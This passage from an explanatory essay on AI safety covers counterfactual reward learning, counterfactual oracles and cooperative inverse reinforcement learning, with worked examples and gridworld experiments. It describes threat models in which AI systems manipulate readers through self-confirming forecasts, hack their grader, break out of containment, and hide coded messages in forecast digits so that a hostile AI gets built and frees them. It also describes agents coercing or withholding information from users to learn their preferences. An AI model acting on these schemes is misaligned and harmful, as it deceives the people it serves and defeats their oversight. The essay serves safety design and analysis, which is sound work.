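$e(h_m)$ is the forecast before the action, including any earlier corrections, and the sum is the average uncorrected forecast after it. The method then adds $T(h_m a)$ to every reward function the process might select from that point on. If an action would have shifted the average forecast, the correction cancels the shift, so the new process is unriggable.

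Their example has two actions. Action $a$ makes $R$ the reward function whatever happens next. Action $a'$ leaves it to the next observation, which is equally likely to select $R$ or $R'$. With $a$ as the default policy, the initial forecast is $R$. After $a'$ the average is $\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 R'$, so the correction is $\tfrac12 R - \tfrac12 R'$:

| What happens | Original reward function | Corrected reward function |
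| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent takes $a$ | $R$ | $R$ |
| It takes $a'$, and the observation selects $R$ | $R$ | $\tfrac32 R - \tfrac12 R'$ |
| It takes $a'$, and the observation selects $R'$ | $R'$ | $\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 R'$ |

The two corrected functions after $a'$ average to $R$, but one of them gives $R'$ a negative weight. If $R'$ counted clean dishes, an agent with that function would gain by dirtying them, though neither of the original functions rewards that. The counterfactual construction avoids this problem here. The default policy leads to $R$ in every environment, so the agent's reward function is $R$.

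The arithmetic also doesn't change a process that is already unriggable, because all the corrections are zero. The chess player that swaps its reward function before the coin toss and then loses on purpose would still do so. Counterfactual learning prevents this if the default policy is to leave the reward functions alone and heads and tails count as different environments. An agent that plays White is then rewarded for White's victory whether or not it has made the swap.

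### An actual and a hypothetical copy of events

Everitt and colleagues reach the same design through causal influence diagrams. Alongside the actual states $S_t$ and the implemented reward functions $\Theta_t$, they add $\tilde\Theta_t$, the reward function that the system would have been running if a default policy, which they call $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, had chosen all the actions. The agent maximizes the expected value of

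$$\sum_t R(S_t; \tilde\Theta_t).$$

The diagram for this agent is a *twin network*. It has one copy of the states, actions and reward functions for what actually happens and another for what would have happened under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. Each reward has an arrow from the actual state and an arrow from the hypothetical reward function. A standard agent can gain reward by tampering because its diagram has an arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $R_2$. The twin network doesn't have that arrow, and no path leads from the agent's actions to $\tilde\Theta_2$.

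One route from the actual reward function to the agent's reward remains. The agent can see $\Theta_2$ before it chooses its next action:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

Another rule for reading diagrams applies here. If every path from a thing to the agent's reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the thing can help the agent only by helping it decide. The agent's only possible reason to influence it is therefore to make it more informative about something else.

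To rule out other paths, Everitt and colleagues make three assumptions. The implemented reward function is *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. (If other people could read it, the agent might change it to impress them.) It is *uninformative* about how states follow one another, so the agent can't study it to predict the world. Reward functions are also *state-based*, meaning they score the state of the world and not the reward parameters. These assumptions imply their Claim 5, that the only instrumental goal the agent may have for the implemented reward function is to make it more informative about its hypothetical counterpart. This goal can be welcome, since it amounts to wanting to know what people would have taught, but the claim does not limit how the agent finds out.

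Their Algorithm 5 turns the design into a procedure for choosing an action. For each candidate policy, the agent does the following:

1. It samples a possible future under that policy, including its own actions, the states and the changes that users make to the reward function.
2. Using Bayes' rule, it samples an intended reward function $\Theta_*$ that fits the whole sequence of events, both the real past and the sampled future.
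3. It returns to the initial state and samples the reward functions that the system would have run if $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ had been acting all along, given that $\Theta_*$.
4. It adds up the rewards that these hypothetical functions give to the future states from step 1.

The agent then follows the policy with the highest total, preferably averaged over many samples.

Step 2 must treat the sampled future as evidence. Suppose a candidate policy visits the user and then acts on the correction. In each sample, the correction helps to determine which $\Theta_*$ the agent draws, so the later actions tend to fit the function that scores them, and the policy does well. If step 2 used only the past, the correction would appear to carry no information, and the agent would have no reason to ask for it.

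The algorithm requires a probability distribution over intended reward functions and a model of how users' corrections depend on them. These requirements are demanding, but Everitt and colleagues argue that the agent can learn to predict the hypothetical corrections from experience, as long as their causes are learnable, stable and the same in the actual and hypothetical copies. They contrast this with *direct learning*, where the agent tries to maximize the intended reward function and treats what users tell it as evidence about that function. A direct learner never observes the intended rewards, so it has no data for learning how feedback relates to them, and the designers must specify this relationship in advance.

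In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, Everitt and colleagues define $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ as the policy of going to the user, who corrects the reward parameters, and staying there. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to know how the user makes corrections. The agent can then predict that under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ the parameters would have come to reward diamonds and penalize rocks, so it fetches the diamond and leaves the rocks without needing the user to make the correction. It gains nothing by setting both parameters to +1, the standard agent's best move, because the actual parameters no longer score its actions.

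### The parents on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a small version of the parent example. The board is four cells wide and three cells high. The agent starts in the middle row, with the father one cell to the west and the mother two cells to the east. Directly north of the agent is money, worth 10 under the banker's reward function $R_B$. Directly south is a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor's reward function $R_D$. Both functions subtract 0.1 for every move. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, walks into a wall, or has made ten moves.

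The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. If it asks neither, its reward function stays an even mix of $R_B$ and $R_D$. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go east three times, which takes it to the mother and then into the wall. Its learning process therefore treats the reward function the mother would name as the right one.

Both agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. There were 36 situations, one for each combination of the twelve cells with the three things an agent could believe: that $R_B$ is right, that $R_D$ is right, or that either is equally likely. The agents explored by taking a random action 10% of the time. The size of each adjustment was $1/n$, where $n$ counts how often the agent had tried that action in that situation. Armstrong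 and colleagues repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up. These are the values of the policies that the agents settled on:

| What the parents would say | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Independent answers | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
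| Always the same answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the counterfactual agent takes one step north and collects the money. The standard agent also knows what the mother will say, but $R_B$ becomes its reward function only after it hears her say it, so it walks to her and back before taking the money. This takes five moves instead of one.

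When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent asks neither of them, because the answer would commit it to the stethoscope, which is worth only 1. Its reward function stays an even mix that values the money at 5, so it goes north, expecting 4.9 after losing 0.1 for the move. Under the answer both parents would have given, the money is worth nothing and the agent scores -0.1. The counterfactual agent gains nothing by avoiding the question, so it goes straight to the stethoscope and earns 0.9.

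When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and acts on his answer. The round trip takes three moves, so the agent expects 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability, an average of 5.2. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the agent pursues the wrong career by the mother's standard and gets −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0. Both agents were slow to learn these policies.

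If the parents always agree, the two learning processes are identical, and both agents ask the father. The counterfactual agent's default policy goes to the mother, but the agent asks the father because his answer always matches hers. By the same arithmetic, if the parents agreed only 90% of the time, the counterfactual agent would do better to walk to the mother.

All these values can be worked out by hand, so the training only adds evidence that ordinary Q-learning finds the policies. The comparison in the last column is also partly circular, because Armstrong and colleagues explicitly take the counterfactual process as the correct one and measure both agents against it. The counterfactual agent is trained to maximize that standard, so it could hardly score lower. If the default policy had been to visit the father, the standard agent would have scored 5.2 with independent answers, the same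 as the counterfactual agent. If the default had been to visit nobody, the counterfactual agent would itself have kept the even mix of reward functions and gone for the money when both parents would say "doctor". The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that the mother is the right person to ask. However, the standard agent's needless walk to her is a mistake by any of these standards, since going directly to the money scores 0.4 more under both $R_B$ and $R_D$.

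## How does a counterfactual oracle learn to give truthful answers?

The agents in the previous section had to work out what people would have taught them under a default policy. A *counterfactual oracle* can learn from real examples instead, because its designers sometimes make the hypothetical situation happen. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle and another design, the low-bandwidth oracle, in a 2017 paper that they revised in 2018. In a forum post announcing the work, *Oracle paper*, Armstrong described the difficulty as stopping an oracle from manipulating its readers without making its answers less accurate.

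Answers affect the world because people act on them. If an oracle that everybody trusts forecasts that a company's share price will collapse by this evening, shareholders sell and the price collapses. This is a *self-confirming prediction*. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the broader term *performative prediction* for any forecast that can change what it forecasts, including one that makes itself false. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found self-confirming predictions in a small experiment. An AI system used a fixed policy to predict the choices of 201 people as they repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two. Their choices changed over time depending on what the system kept predicting, and these changes made its predictions more accurate.

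An oracle rewarded for accuracy can exploit predictions that come true because they are published. If "the price will collapse" and "the price will hold" would each come true once published, the oracle can pick whichever earns the higher score. That score does not depend on which outcome is better for people.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke's remedy is to score an answer only if nobody has read it. Each question is a separate episode:

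1. Somebody asks about a quantity $F$ that a machine will be able to measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle writes its answer, $x$, to a protected store.
3. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, a random device triggers an *erasure*, which hides the answer from everybody. The episode then continues until $F$ is known, and an automatic system scores $x$ against it.
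4. If there is no erasure, the episode ends immediately with a reward of 0. Only then do people read the answer.

The score comes from a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it really believes. (The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report does worse.) For a single number, one suitable rule is the negative squared error, $-(x-F)^2$. The oracle's expected reward is then

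$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[-(x-F)^2 \mid \text{erasure}\big] = -\varepsilon\Big[\big(x-\mathbb{E}(F\mid\text{erasure})\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(F\mid\text{erasure})\Big].$$

The random device fixes $\varepsilon$, so the answer can't change it. The answer can't change the mean or the variance of $F$ after an erasure either, because nobody has read it. The oracle therefore controls only the squared term, which is smallest when

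$$x = \mathbb{E}(F \mid \text{erasure}).$$

A manipulative answer does not increase the oracle's reward. It can only influence someone who reads it, and if someone does read it, the reward has already been fixed at 0.

If designers scored published answers instead, both the mean and the variance of $F$ would depend on $x$, and the oracle could improve its score by making the outcome easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring published prediction is exactly 70%, the closest to 90% that doesn't trigger the extra care, even though it leads to the highest mortality.

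A counterfactual oracle would answer 90%, because the patient would get no extra care if the prediction stayed hidden. The doctors would read the answer and treat the patient, lowering the risk to 20%. The prediction would no longer match the patient's actual risk, but it would have given the doctors the information they needed.

### Forecasting profits for 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. A neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units learned to forecast their profits. If the forecast stayed hidden, a company earned its base profit. If the forecast was public, the profit changed to

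$$0.7 \times \text{base} + 0.6 \times \text{forecast}.$$

In a worked example (the figures are not from the paper), a company has a base profit of 6, and the counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6. Once people read that answer, the profit becomes $4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8$. A forecaster trained on the profits that followed its published forecasts would then raise its forecast, which would raise the profit again, until both reached 10.5.

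| Forecaster | Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual oracle | 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Forecaster trained on published outcomes | 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

In the experiment, the oracle's error fell to zero on erased questions but not on published ones. This follows from the formula, since the oracle forecasts the base and the published profit is always 1.3 times the base.

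This modest test confirms that ordinary training finds the answer the derivation predicts when a small network has no means of tricking anyone. The test also leaves out the freedom to choose among several self-confirming forecasts, which is what makes such forecasts worrying, because the profit formula allows only one for each company.

### The price of an erasure

If the device erases 1% of answers, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions, and the users never see those 1,000 answers. In the hospital, doctors would not see the prediction for one patient in a hundred, and some of those patients would go without care they needed. Raising the erasure rate to 10% would cut the number of questions to about 10,000, but it would hide the prediction for one patient in ten.

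The oracle can be scored only on questions whose answers a machine can check, which includes share prices and profits but not the best policy on housing. Long-range questions are also slow to score, because a ten-year forecast can't be checked until the ten years have passed.

Users can also undo an erasure by asking again. If a second answer becomes public while the first is waiting for its score, readers may act on it and change the outcome used to score the first. The oracle is then trained on an outcome it influenced. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect this to happen in practice, since people will want answers to all their questions and can rephrase a question or split it up.

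A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested that the oracle should assume that all its future answers will be erased too. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be predicting an event with probability $\varepsilon^n$ for $n$ questions, in which users would probably be very frustrated. With an erasure rate $\varepsilon$ of 1% and three questions, that probability is one in a million. He thought it better to lower $\varepsilon$ than to let people ask again.

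### An answer about a different world

The answer $\mathbb{E}(F \mid \text{erasure})$ describes a world in which nobody read it. That suited the doctors, who wanted to know what would happen if they did nothing special, but it is less useful to people who want to know what will actually happen. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that people who consult an oracle intend to read the answer, so the assumption that they never learn it is false from the start.

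In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Announcing a probability of 0.1 makes the actual probability 0.1, and the same is true of 0.9. An answer of 0.8 is also self-consistent, but unstable. An oracle that must report one self-consistent number has to choose among these outcomes, and a capable system could learn to choose the ones it happened to favour.

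Heitzig proposes reporting a set of values. He asks for the smallest set $C$ that satisfies

$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\},$$

where $f(C')$ is the probability of success if the oracle gives the answer $C'$. Readers may narrow the set down and act on any part of it, and what then happens will still lie within the set. Every value in the set is also one that some such reading would bring about. Under a mild condition on how readers react, and with answers restricted to intervals, the result runs from the value without any information to the self-confirming value that repeated questioning would reach. For the company with a base profit of 6, that would be the range from 6 to 10.5.

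Like the set, the counterfactual question leaves the oracle nothing to choose, because it has only one correct answer. Heitzig's complaint is therefore about usefulness. His method requires estimating how people would react to every possible answer, which a counterfactual oracle never has to do. Heitzig's method is also harder to train because, as he notes, proper scoring rules are difficult to design for sets.

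Accuracy after publication is not always a good goal. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability occur. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), calibrated forecasts are always achievable, even when they influence the outcome. But they can settle into a poor equilibrium, where they match the outcome probabilities exactly while explaining none of the variation between cases.

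Another way to get answers about the actual world is to ask what would happen under each action the reader might take. Once the action is fixed, the forecast can't influence the outcome through the reader's decision, but it can still influence which action the reader picks. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. One action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports the true chances, the reader picks the first action, and the predictor's expected score is about −0.69. If it reports only a 20% chance for the first action, the reader picks the second, and the expected score rises to about −0.56, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

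Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and reward each with its own score minus the others' average. A more predictable action raises every predictor's score equally, so a predictor gains nothing by steering the reader towards it. Assuming that every predictor knows the true probabilities, Hudson proves that honest predictions form an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the reader picks the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. In a toy environment, training on this objective made predictions more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour that models had already learned.

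### Random training episodes

In the forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai explains the erasure rule as a way of training a machine-learning system. An erasure means that the present question has become a training example. The system learns from the difference between its hidden answer and a label that it could not influence. It keeps learning while in use, so it can adapt as the world changes.

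Training only on historical data leaves open how the oracle will behave once people start reading its answers, because old data contain no cases in which those answers could have affected events. The oracle might predict what will actually happen, or what would happen without the prediction. Random erasure settles this by training the oracle on the same kinds of questions that people ask it in use. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano values this feature most. If the system can't tell in advance which cases will become training data, then a system that behaves well on those cases must also behave well on the rest. He considers the full procedure excessive for most present uses and sees it mainly as a check that a robust form of supervised learning exists.

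Real erasures also avoid a problem with hypothetical questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a question-answering "Scientist AI", suggests asking it how probable an event is, assuming somebody immediately deletes its output. But if that assumption contradicts the system's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could look valid. An oracle whose answers are sometimes erased has evidence about what happens afterwards. The paper also proposes using a second copy of the system to assess whether revealing an answer might cause harm, and this check could also be applied to a counterfactual oracle's answers.

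Christiano also asked Armstrong whether the oracle needed a reward function or whether a simple sequence predictor would do. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that a sequence predictor would do. The predictor receives a series of observations, with a special marker added whenever its last prediction was erased. To answer a new question, it predicts the next observation as if the marker had just appeared. As long as no information leaks out, the prediction doesn't affect the probability of that observation.

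The designers can also use this version to measure how much a prediction might manipulate its readers, by comparing the prediction that assumes an erasure with the one that does not. For the company with a base profit of 6, these predictions would be 6 and 10.5, so publication could account for the difference of 4.5.

### Is it safe?

Armstrong and O'Rorke conclude that their oracles are safe and useful. Dai calls this claim wrong or misleading, because the design deals with only some of the dangers. For example, an oracle that has to approximate human behaviour might predict a humanlike agent with values that no human has.

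One commenter on *Oracle paper* described an oracle that gives the same dangerous answer to every question until someone eventually reads it and releases the oracle, which then collects the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before anyone reads the answer, so an oracle that maximizes only the current episode's reward gains nothing from being released. The commenter asked whether this just assumed that the AI would behave well. Armstrong answered that designers supply the reward function, and can define it for a single episode and train the oracle one episode at a time.

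That reply settles what the reward function favours, but a trained system may not pursue exactly that. In the discussion below Dai's post, a commenter called Ofer imagined a learning algorithm that randomizes all of a model's parameters whenever the model fails an episode and leaves them unchanged when it succeeds. After many episodes, the remaining model will probably be one whose behaviour helps it succeed in later episodes, even though the algorithm checks only the current one. The participants came to agree that ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts parameters to reduce the current error, has no obvious mechanism of this kind. But training might still produce a model that optimizes for success in future episodes if such models are simpler or easier to find.

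Alex Turner objected in the same discussion that the grader is a physical machine, which an oracle might hack instead of answering correctly. Even if the machine were hard to hack, the designers would still be running a system that looks for ways to do harm. Dai first replied that the risk seemed much smaller if the machine only computes the distance between two numbers. He later accepted that even an oracle that cares about its true error, whatever the grader reports, could reduce that error by breaking out and changing the outcome. The designers would need a system that minimizes its error while ignoring its influence on the outcome, and Dai considered that a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

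In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor only on a fixed dataset, so that the consequences of its published answers never affect its training. It could then forecast the effects of its own answers without ever having been rewarded for causing them. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that nothing would lead training to one of these rare predictors. Their proof depends on assumptions about how training behaves, and they specify an essential step, separating factual claims from reports of what people said, only as a list of requirements. A fixed dataset also lacks what Christiano valued in random erasure, fresh training examples from the questions people are asking.

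### When several oracles answer

Erasing one oracle's answer doesn't hide other oracles' answers. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what prices would be if nobody read its own forecast but people still read the other one, so its forecast describes a world that the other forecast has changed.

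Suppose that two oracles with independent erasures forecast the profit of the company with a base profit of 6. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, the profit depends on the second oracle's published forecast, $f$, so the first learns to answer $4.2 + 0.6f$. The second learns to respond to the first's forecast in the same way. If both start at 6, their next answers are 7.8, then 8.88, then about 9.53. They approach 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that the design was supposed to avoid, even though neither oracle learns from questions on which people read its own answer. If readers responded in a more complicated way, there might be several such forecasts.

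A commenter on Dai's post pointed to a remedy: everyone uses the same random number generator, so that all the answers are hidden at the same time. In the example, both oracles would then learn to answer 6. This requires competitors to cooperate. Somebody also has to decide which systems count as oracles, since people and many existing programs also make predictions that move markets.

Designers might instead ask an oracle to imagine a world in which it doesn't exist. But people in that world would still want an answer, so they might build another oracle, and the original would have to predict what that one says. Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding self-confirming forecasts requires imagining a world where oracles cannot exist. Nobody knows how to train for that, because designers cannot randomly create such a world and collect data from it. The answers might also be of little use. People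 in a world without AI systems could still research how to make AI safe, but they would not produce a good policy for delaying a dangerous system. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the oracle in the hypothetical world with a simpler one that gives fixed probabilities, which would keep that world closer to the real one.

### Messages from the erasure world

The derivation of the truthful answer also assumed that nobody reads an erased answer before it is scored, but a hostile AI might. Suppose an oracle has to forecast a number two days ahead, and that if its answer stays hidden, a hostile AI will seize power tomorrow. That AI could read the stored answer and make the number match it. It could do this only for answers containing a message that would persuade people to build the hostile AI sooner, perhaps hidden in the last digits of the forecast. The oracle is rewarded only when its answer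 is erased, so it would have a reason to include the message. If 1% of answers were erased, people would read the message the other 99% of the time.

This bargain works only if the hostile AI arises and takes control before the forecast is due. The AI must also be willing to spend effort in a world where nobody saw the message to benefit its counterpart in a world where people did, which only some theories of rational choice recommend. With one oracle, the bargain can make a hostile AI arrive sooner, but it can't produce one that wasn't already coming.

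Using several oracles makes the problem worse. If their forecasting periods overlap, each can pass the message to an earlier one, so a hostile AI decades away could influence the present. Oracles might also cooperate without a hostile AI in their future, each writing a message that leads people to build a system that will reward them all. A commenter on *Oracle paper* described a related risk within a single episode. An oracle might reason that if it gives a dangerous answer, similar oracles have probably already done the same. Giving the answer would then raise its estimate of the chance that one of them has taken power and is about to free it.

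Armstrong found no clean solution, but he and others on the forum suggested several precautions:

- Ask only about the next few minutes, which leaves a hostile AI almost no time to take over and reward the oracle.
- Agree on a date that no oracle's forecasting period may cross, to break the chain.
- Score an oracle only when the answers of all other oracles published during its forecasting period have been hidden as well.
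- After an erasure, stop using oracles until the forecasting period ends, and compensate customers from an insurance fund.
- Shut an oracle down without reward if a hostile takeover seems imminent.

Most of these precautions limit how far ahead people can ask about, or how often they can ask. They also protect people only if other oracle owners follow them, and an owner who ignores them gets longer-range forecasts than everyone else.

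## What does counterfactual reward learning cost?

A counterfactual agent can't gain by influencing what it is taught, but its designers have to choose a default policy, and that choice determines which teaching counts toward its reward function. The proof that the agent is uninfluenceable holds for any default policy, even one under which nobody would teach the agent anything.

### Choosing the default policy

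Ideally, the default policy would get people to teach the agent a lot without affecting what they teach. This is hard because people mostly correct a machine in response to something it does. Everitt and colleagues want the policy to influence the hypothetical reward function as little as possible, so that this function is a good indication of what an unmanipulated user wants.

In their rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the user corrects the initial reward for rocks only if the agent visits the user. This shows how a policy can have too little influence.

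| Default policy | What people would teach | How much the policy would sway them | What the agent fetches | Reward by the intended function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never switched on | Only what they would have written down anyway | Not at all | Both rocks | −2 |
| Do nothing | Their reactions to an idle machine | A little | Both rocks | −2 |
| Go to the user and wait | Corrections to a machine in front of them | Possibly a lot | The diamond | 1 |

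The counterfactual in which the agent was never switched on works in the envelope example because somebody would write the note whether or not the agent was running. But if the reward function comes from feedback on the agent's behaviour, an agent that is off gets no feedback, so all the errors in the initial reward function remain.

Doing nothing is nearly as neutral, but the owners of an idle robot might decide that it needs a bigger reward for moving, and so correct a fault it doesn't have. The robot gets the most teaching by waiting beside the user, but this puts pressure on the user, who may give whatever feedback will make it leave. This problem doesn't appear in the gridworld because the user there always gives the right correction.

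Designers must also define the policy in terms that a machine can apply. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if a learning process consists of asking a parent, somebody has to define "asking" and "parent". They warn that this could require solving the symbol grounding problem, which is how to connect symbols to the things they stand for.

### Corrections that do not count

Suppose an office robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers. A short route lets it deliver ten parcels a day, but it knocks over a vase on the way. A longer route allows eight parcels and breaks nothing. On the first evening, the user finds the pieces and adds a penalty of 10 for each broken vase. Under the corrected reward function, the short route is worth 10 − 10 = 0 and the long route is worth 8.

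But the robot's default policy is to go to the user and wait. If it had done that, no vase would have fallen and the user would not have thought about vases. The hypothetical reward function therefore contains no penalty, so the short route still scores 10 and the robot breaks another vase the next day.

The correction does carry some information. It shows that the user dislikes breakages, which may raise the probability, $q$, that the user would have mentioned vases while the robot waited. The short route then has an expected score of

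$$10 - 10q,$$

so the robot changes its route only if $q$ is greater than 0.2. If the robot knows that the user would have mentioned vases in just one case out of ten, repeating the correction achieves nothing.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update for this reason. This is a serious drawback because online reward learning is attractive for the corrections people give after seeing the agent exploit a bad reward function, and the default policy tends to rule those out. Designers could choose a default policy under which the user reviews descriptions of possible plans, including the route past the vases, but they would have to guess which accidents to describe.

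Uncertainty about what people would have taught can also make the agent more careful. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent planning for several possible reward functions may cause fewer side effects. If the office robot assigned a probability of 0.3 from the start to there being a penalty for broken vases, it would take the long route on the first day.

### Inferring lessons that nobody gave

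An agent can directly observe the teaching that determines its reward function only while it follows its default policy. If that policy is to wait beside its user, a delivery robot that follows it delivers no parcels. Once the robot leaves to work, it has to infer what it would have been taught had it stayed, using a causal model of how people teach. This can slow its learning considerably.

In the gridworld with two parents, the designers gave the agent the correct probabilities for the parents' answers. Learning how the answers are related would have been harder. Suppose a child can ask only one parent in each episode, and each parent says "banker" half the time. The child would see the same pattern of answers whether its parents always agreed or answered independently, however many episodes it recorded. The difference matters when the default policy is to ask the mother, because the father's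 answer is a good substitute for hers only if the two agree. The child would need to hear both parents in the same episode to find out whether they do.

Armstrong and O'Rourke note that their definition of the policy counterfactual depends on which environment model is used, although different models may be equivalent for the agent. Data from actual events may therefore not be enough to determine what would have happened under the default policy.

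Everitt and colleagues require corrections to have learnable, stable causes that are the same in the actual and hypothetical worlds, and this is hard to achieve. The agent needs to have seen the user respond to a wide enough range of situations, and those responses need to remain good evidence of how the user would respond. After the robot breaks several vases, the real user may become suspicious and correct everything it does, while the hypothetical user has no reason to be suspicious. If the robot doesn't model the cause of that change, it will attribute the real user's habits to the hypothetical user. The problem is likely to grow with time, since a year with a busy robot and a year with an idle one could leave the same person with very different views.

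Designers could collect better evidence by making the agent follow the default policy in randomly chosen episodes, much as the counterfactual oracle relies on random erasures. The agent would do no useful work during those episodes.

Counterfactual reward learning also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to replay events from the beginning under the default policy to score a single plan. An exact calculation repeats this for every possible environment. With two actions and two observations at each step, there are 4 distinguishable deterministic environments that last one step, 64 that last two, 16,384 that last three and over a billion that last four. Random sampling avoids adding up all these cases, but every sample still requires a replay, which gets longer as the agent keeps running.

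### The motive to find out

An uninfluenceable agent can't change what it should expect to learn, but it can still gain by learning sooner. Take the choice between the money, worth 10 under $R_B$, and the stethoscope, worth 1 under $R_D$, with both functions equally likely and no cost for moving. Without more information, the agent takes the money and expects 5. If it finds out which function is right before choosing, it expects $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 5.5$. In general, the value of finding out is

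$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[\max_a R(a)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_R\big[R(a)\big],$$

which is never negative and here equals 0.5. Uninfluenceability doesn't remove this gain or restrict how the agent gets its information.

This motive is often welcome, because it leads the agent to ask people what they want. But Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might also interrogate its user by force. If neither candidate reward function penalizes force, the agent will use it whenever it works faster than asking politely. A possible penalty may not stop the agent either, because it has to decide how to question people before it knows what they think of its methods. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the right reward function deducts 2 for forceful questioning. The expected penalty is 0.4, less than the 0.5 that the answer is worth, so the agent uses force.

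An assistant can seek information in harmful ways without using force, such as by limiting what a person observes. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that shares a person's reward function but has to learn what that function is. They define the assistant as *interfering* with the person's observations if it takes an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. They prove that an assistant may need to interfere to learn the preferences of someone who decides by immediate outcomes.

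For example, a shopper might be choosing between a red lamp and a blue one. If a label shows that the red lamp is faulty, she buys the blue one whichever colour she prefers, so the assistant learns nothing about her taste. If the assistant hides the label, it can learn which colour she likes from her choice. She may take home a faulty lamp, but the assistant can use this knowledge to make better purchases for her later.

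This motive disappears if the person plays optimally or has a separate channel for telling the assistant their preferences. Emmons and colleagues also show that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, so they call the behavior interference rather than deception. Giving people an easy way to state their preferences would probably also reduce the incentive to use harmful methods in other designs, since an agent gains little by extracting an answer it can get by asking.

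### Learning the intended reward directly

Direct learning, the other uninfluenceable design, needs no default policy. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a fixed parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over $\theta$ and updates it based on the human's actions.

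A direct learner would handle the broken vase better. The user's complaint is evidence about $\theta$ even though the robot's own accident prompted it, so the robot can learn the penalty and switch to the long route. But how much it learns depends on the *likelihood* that its designers supply, which is the probability of each piece of feedback given each value of $\theta$.

In an example from the same paper, a human makes two office items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.52, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this as a preference for paperclips would make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, to signal that the two are almost equally valuable, a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50.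 The human gives up 0.04, and the robot's work is worth 3.2 more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect users to depart from expert behaviour to teach the robot. A robot that models its users as working alone may misread them.

Designers commonly assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they make mistakes but choose better options more often. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. The agent may also not know which options people are choosing from. If the chocolate cake has sold out, a customer who buys carrot cake has not shown a preference for carrot over chocolate. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that some errors of this kind are very harmful, while others cause no expected loss.

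Direct learning also takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a planning problem with one decision-maker and a hidden state, which is far easier than the general two-player problem. But the planner still has to choose what the human would do for every possible $\theta$. According to *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), this produces $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A^R|$ branches at each step, where $|A^H|$ and $|A^R|$ are the numbers of human and robot actions and $|\Theta|$ is the number of possible parameters. With five actions each and four possible parameters, there are 3,125 branches per step.

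### When should a robot ignore an order?

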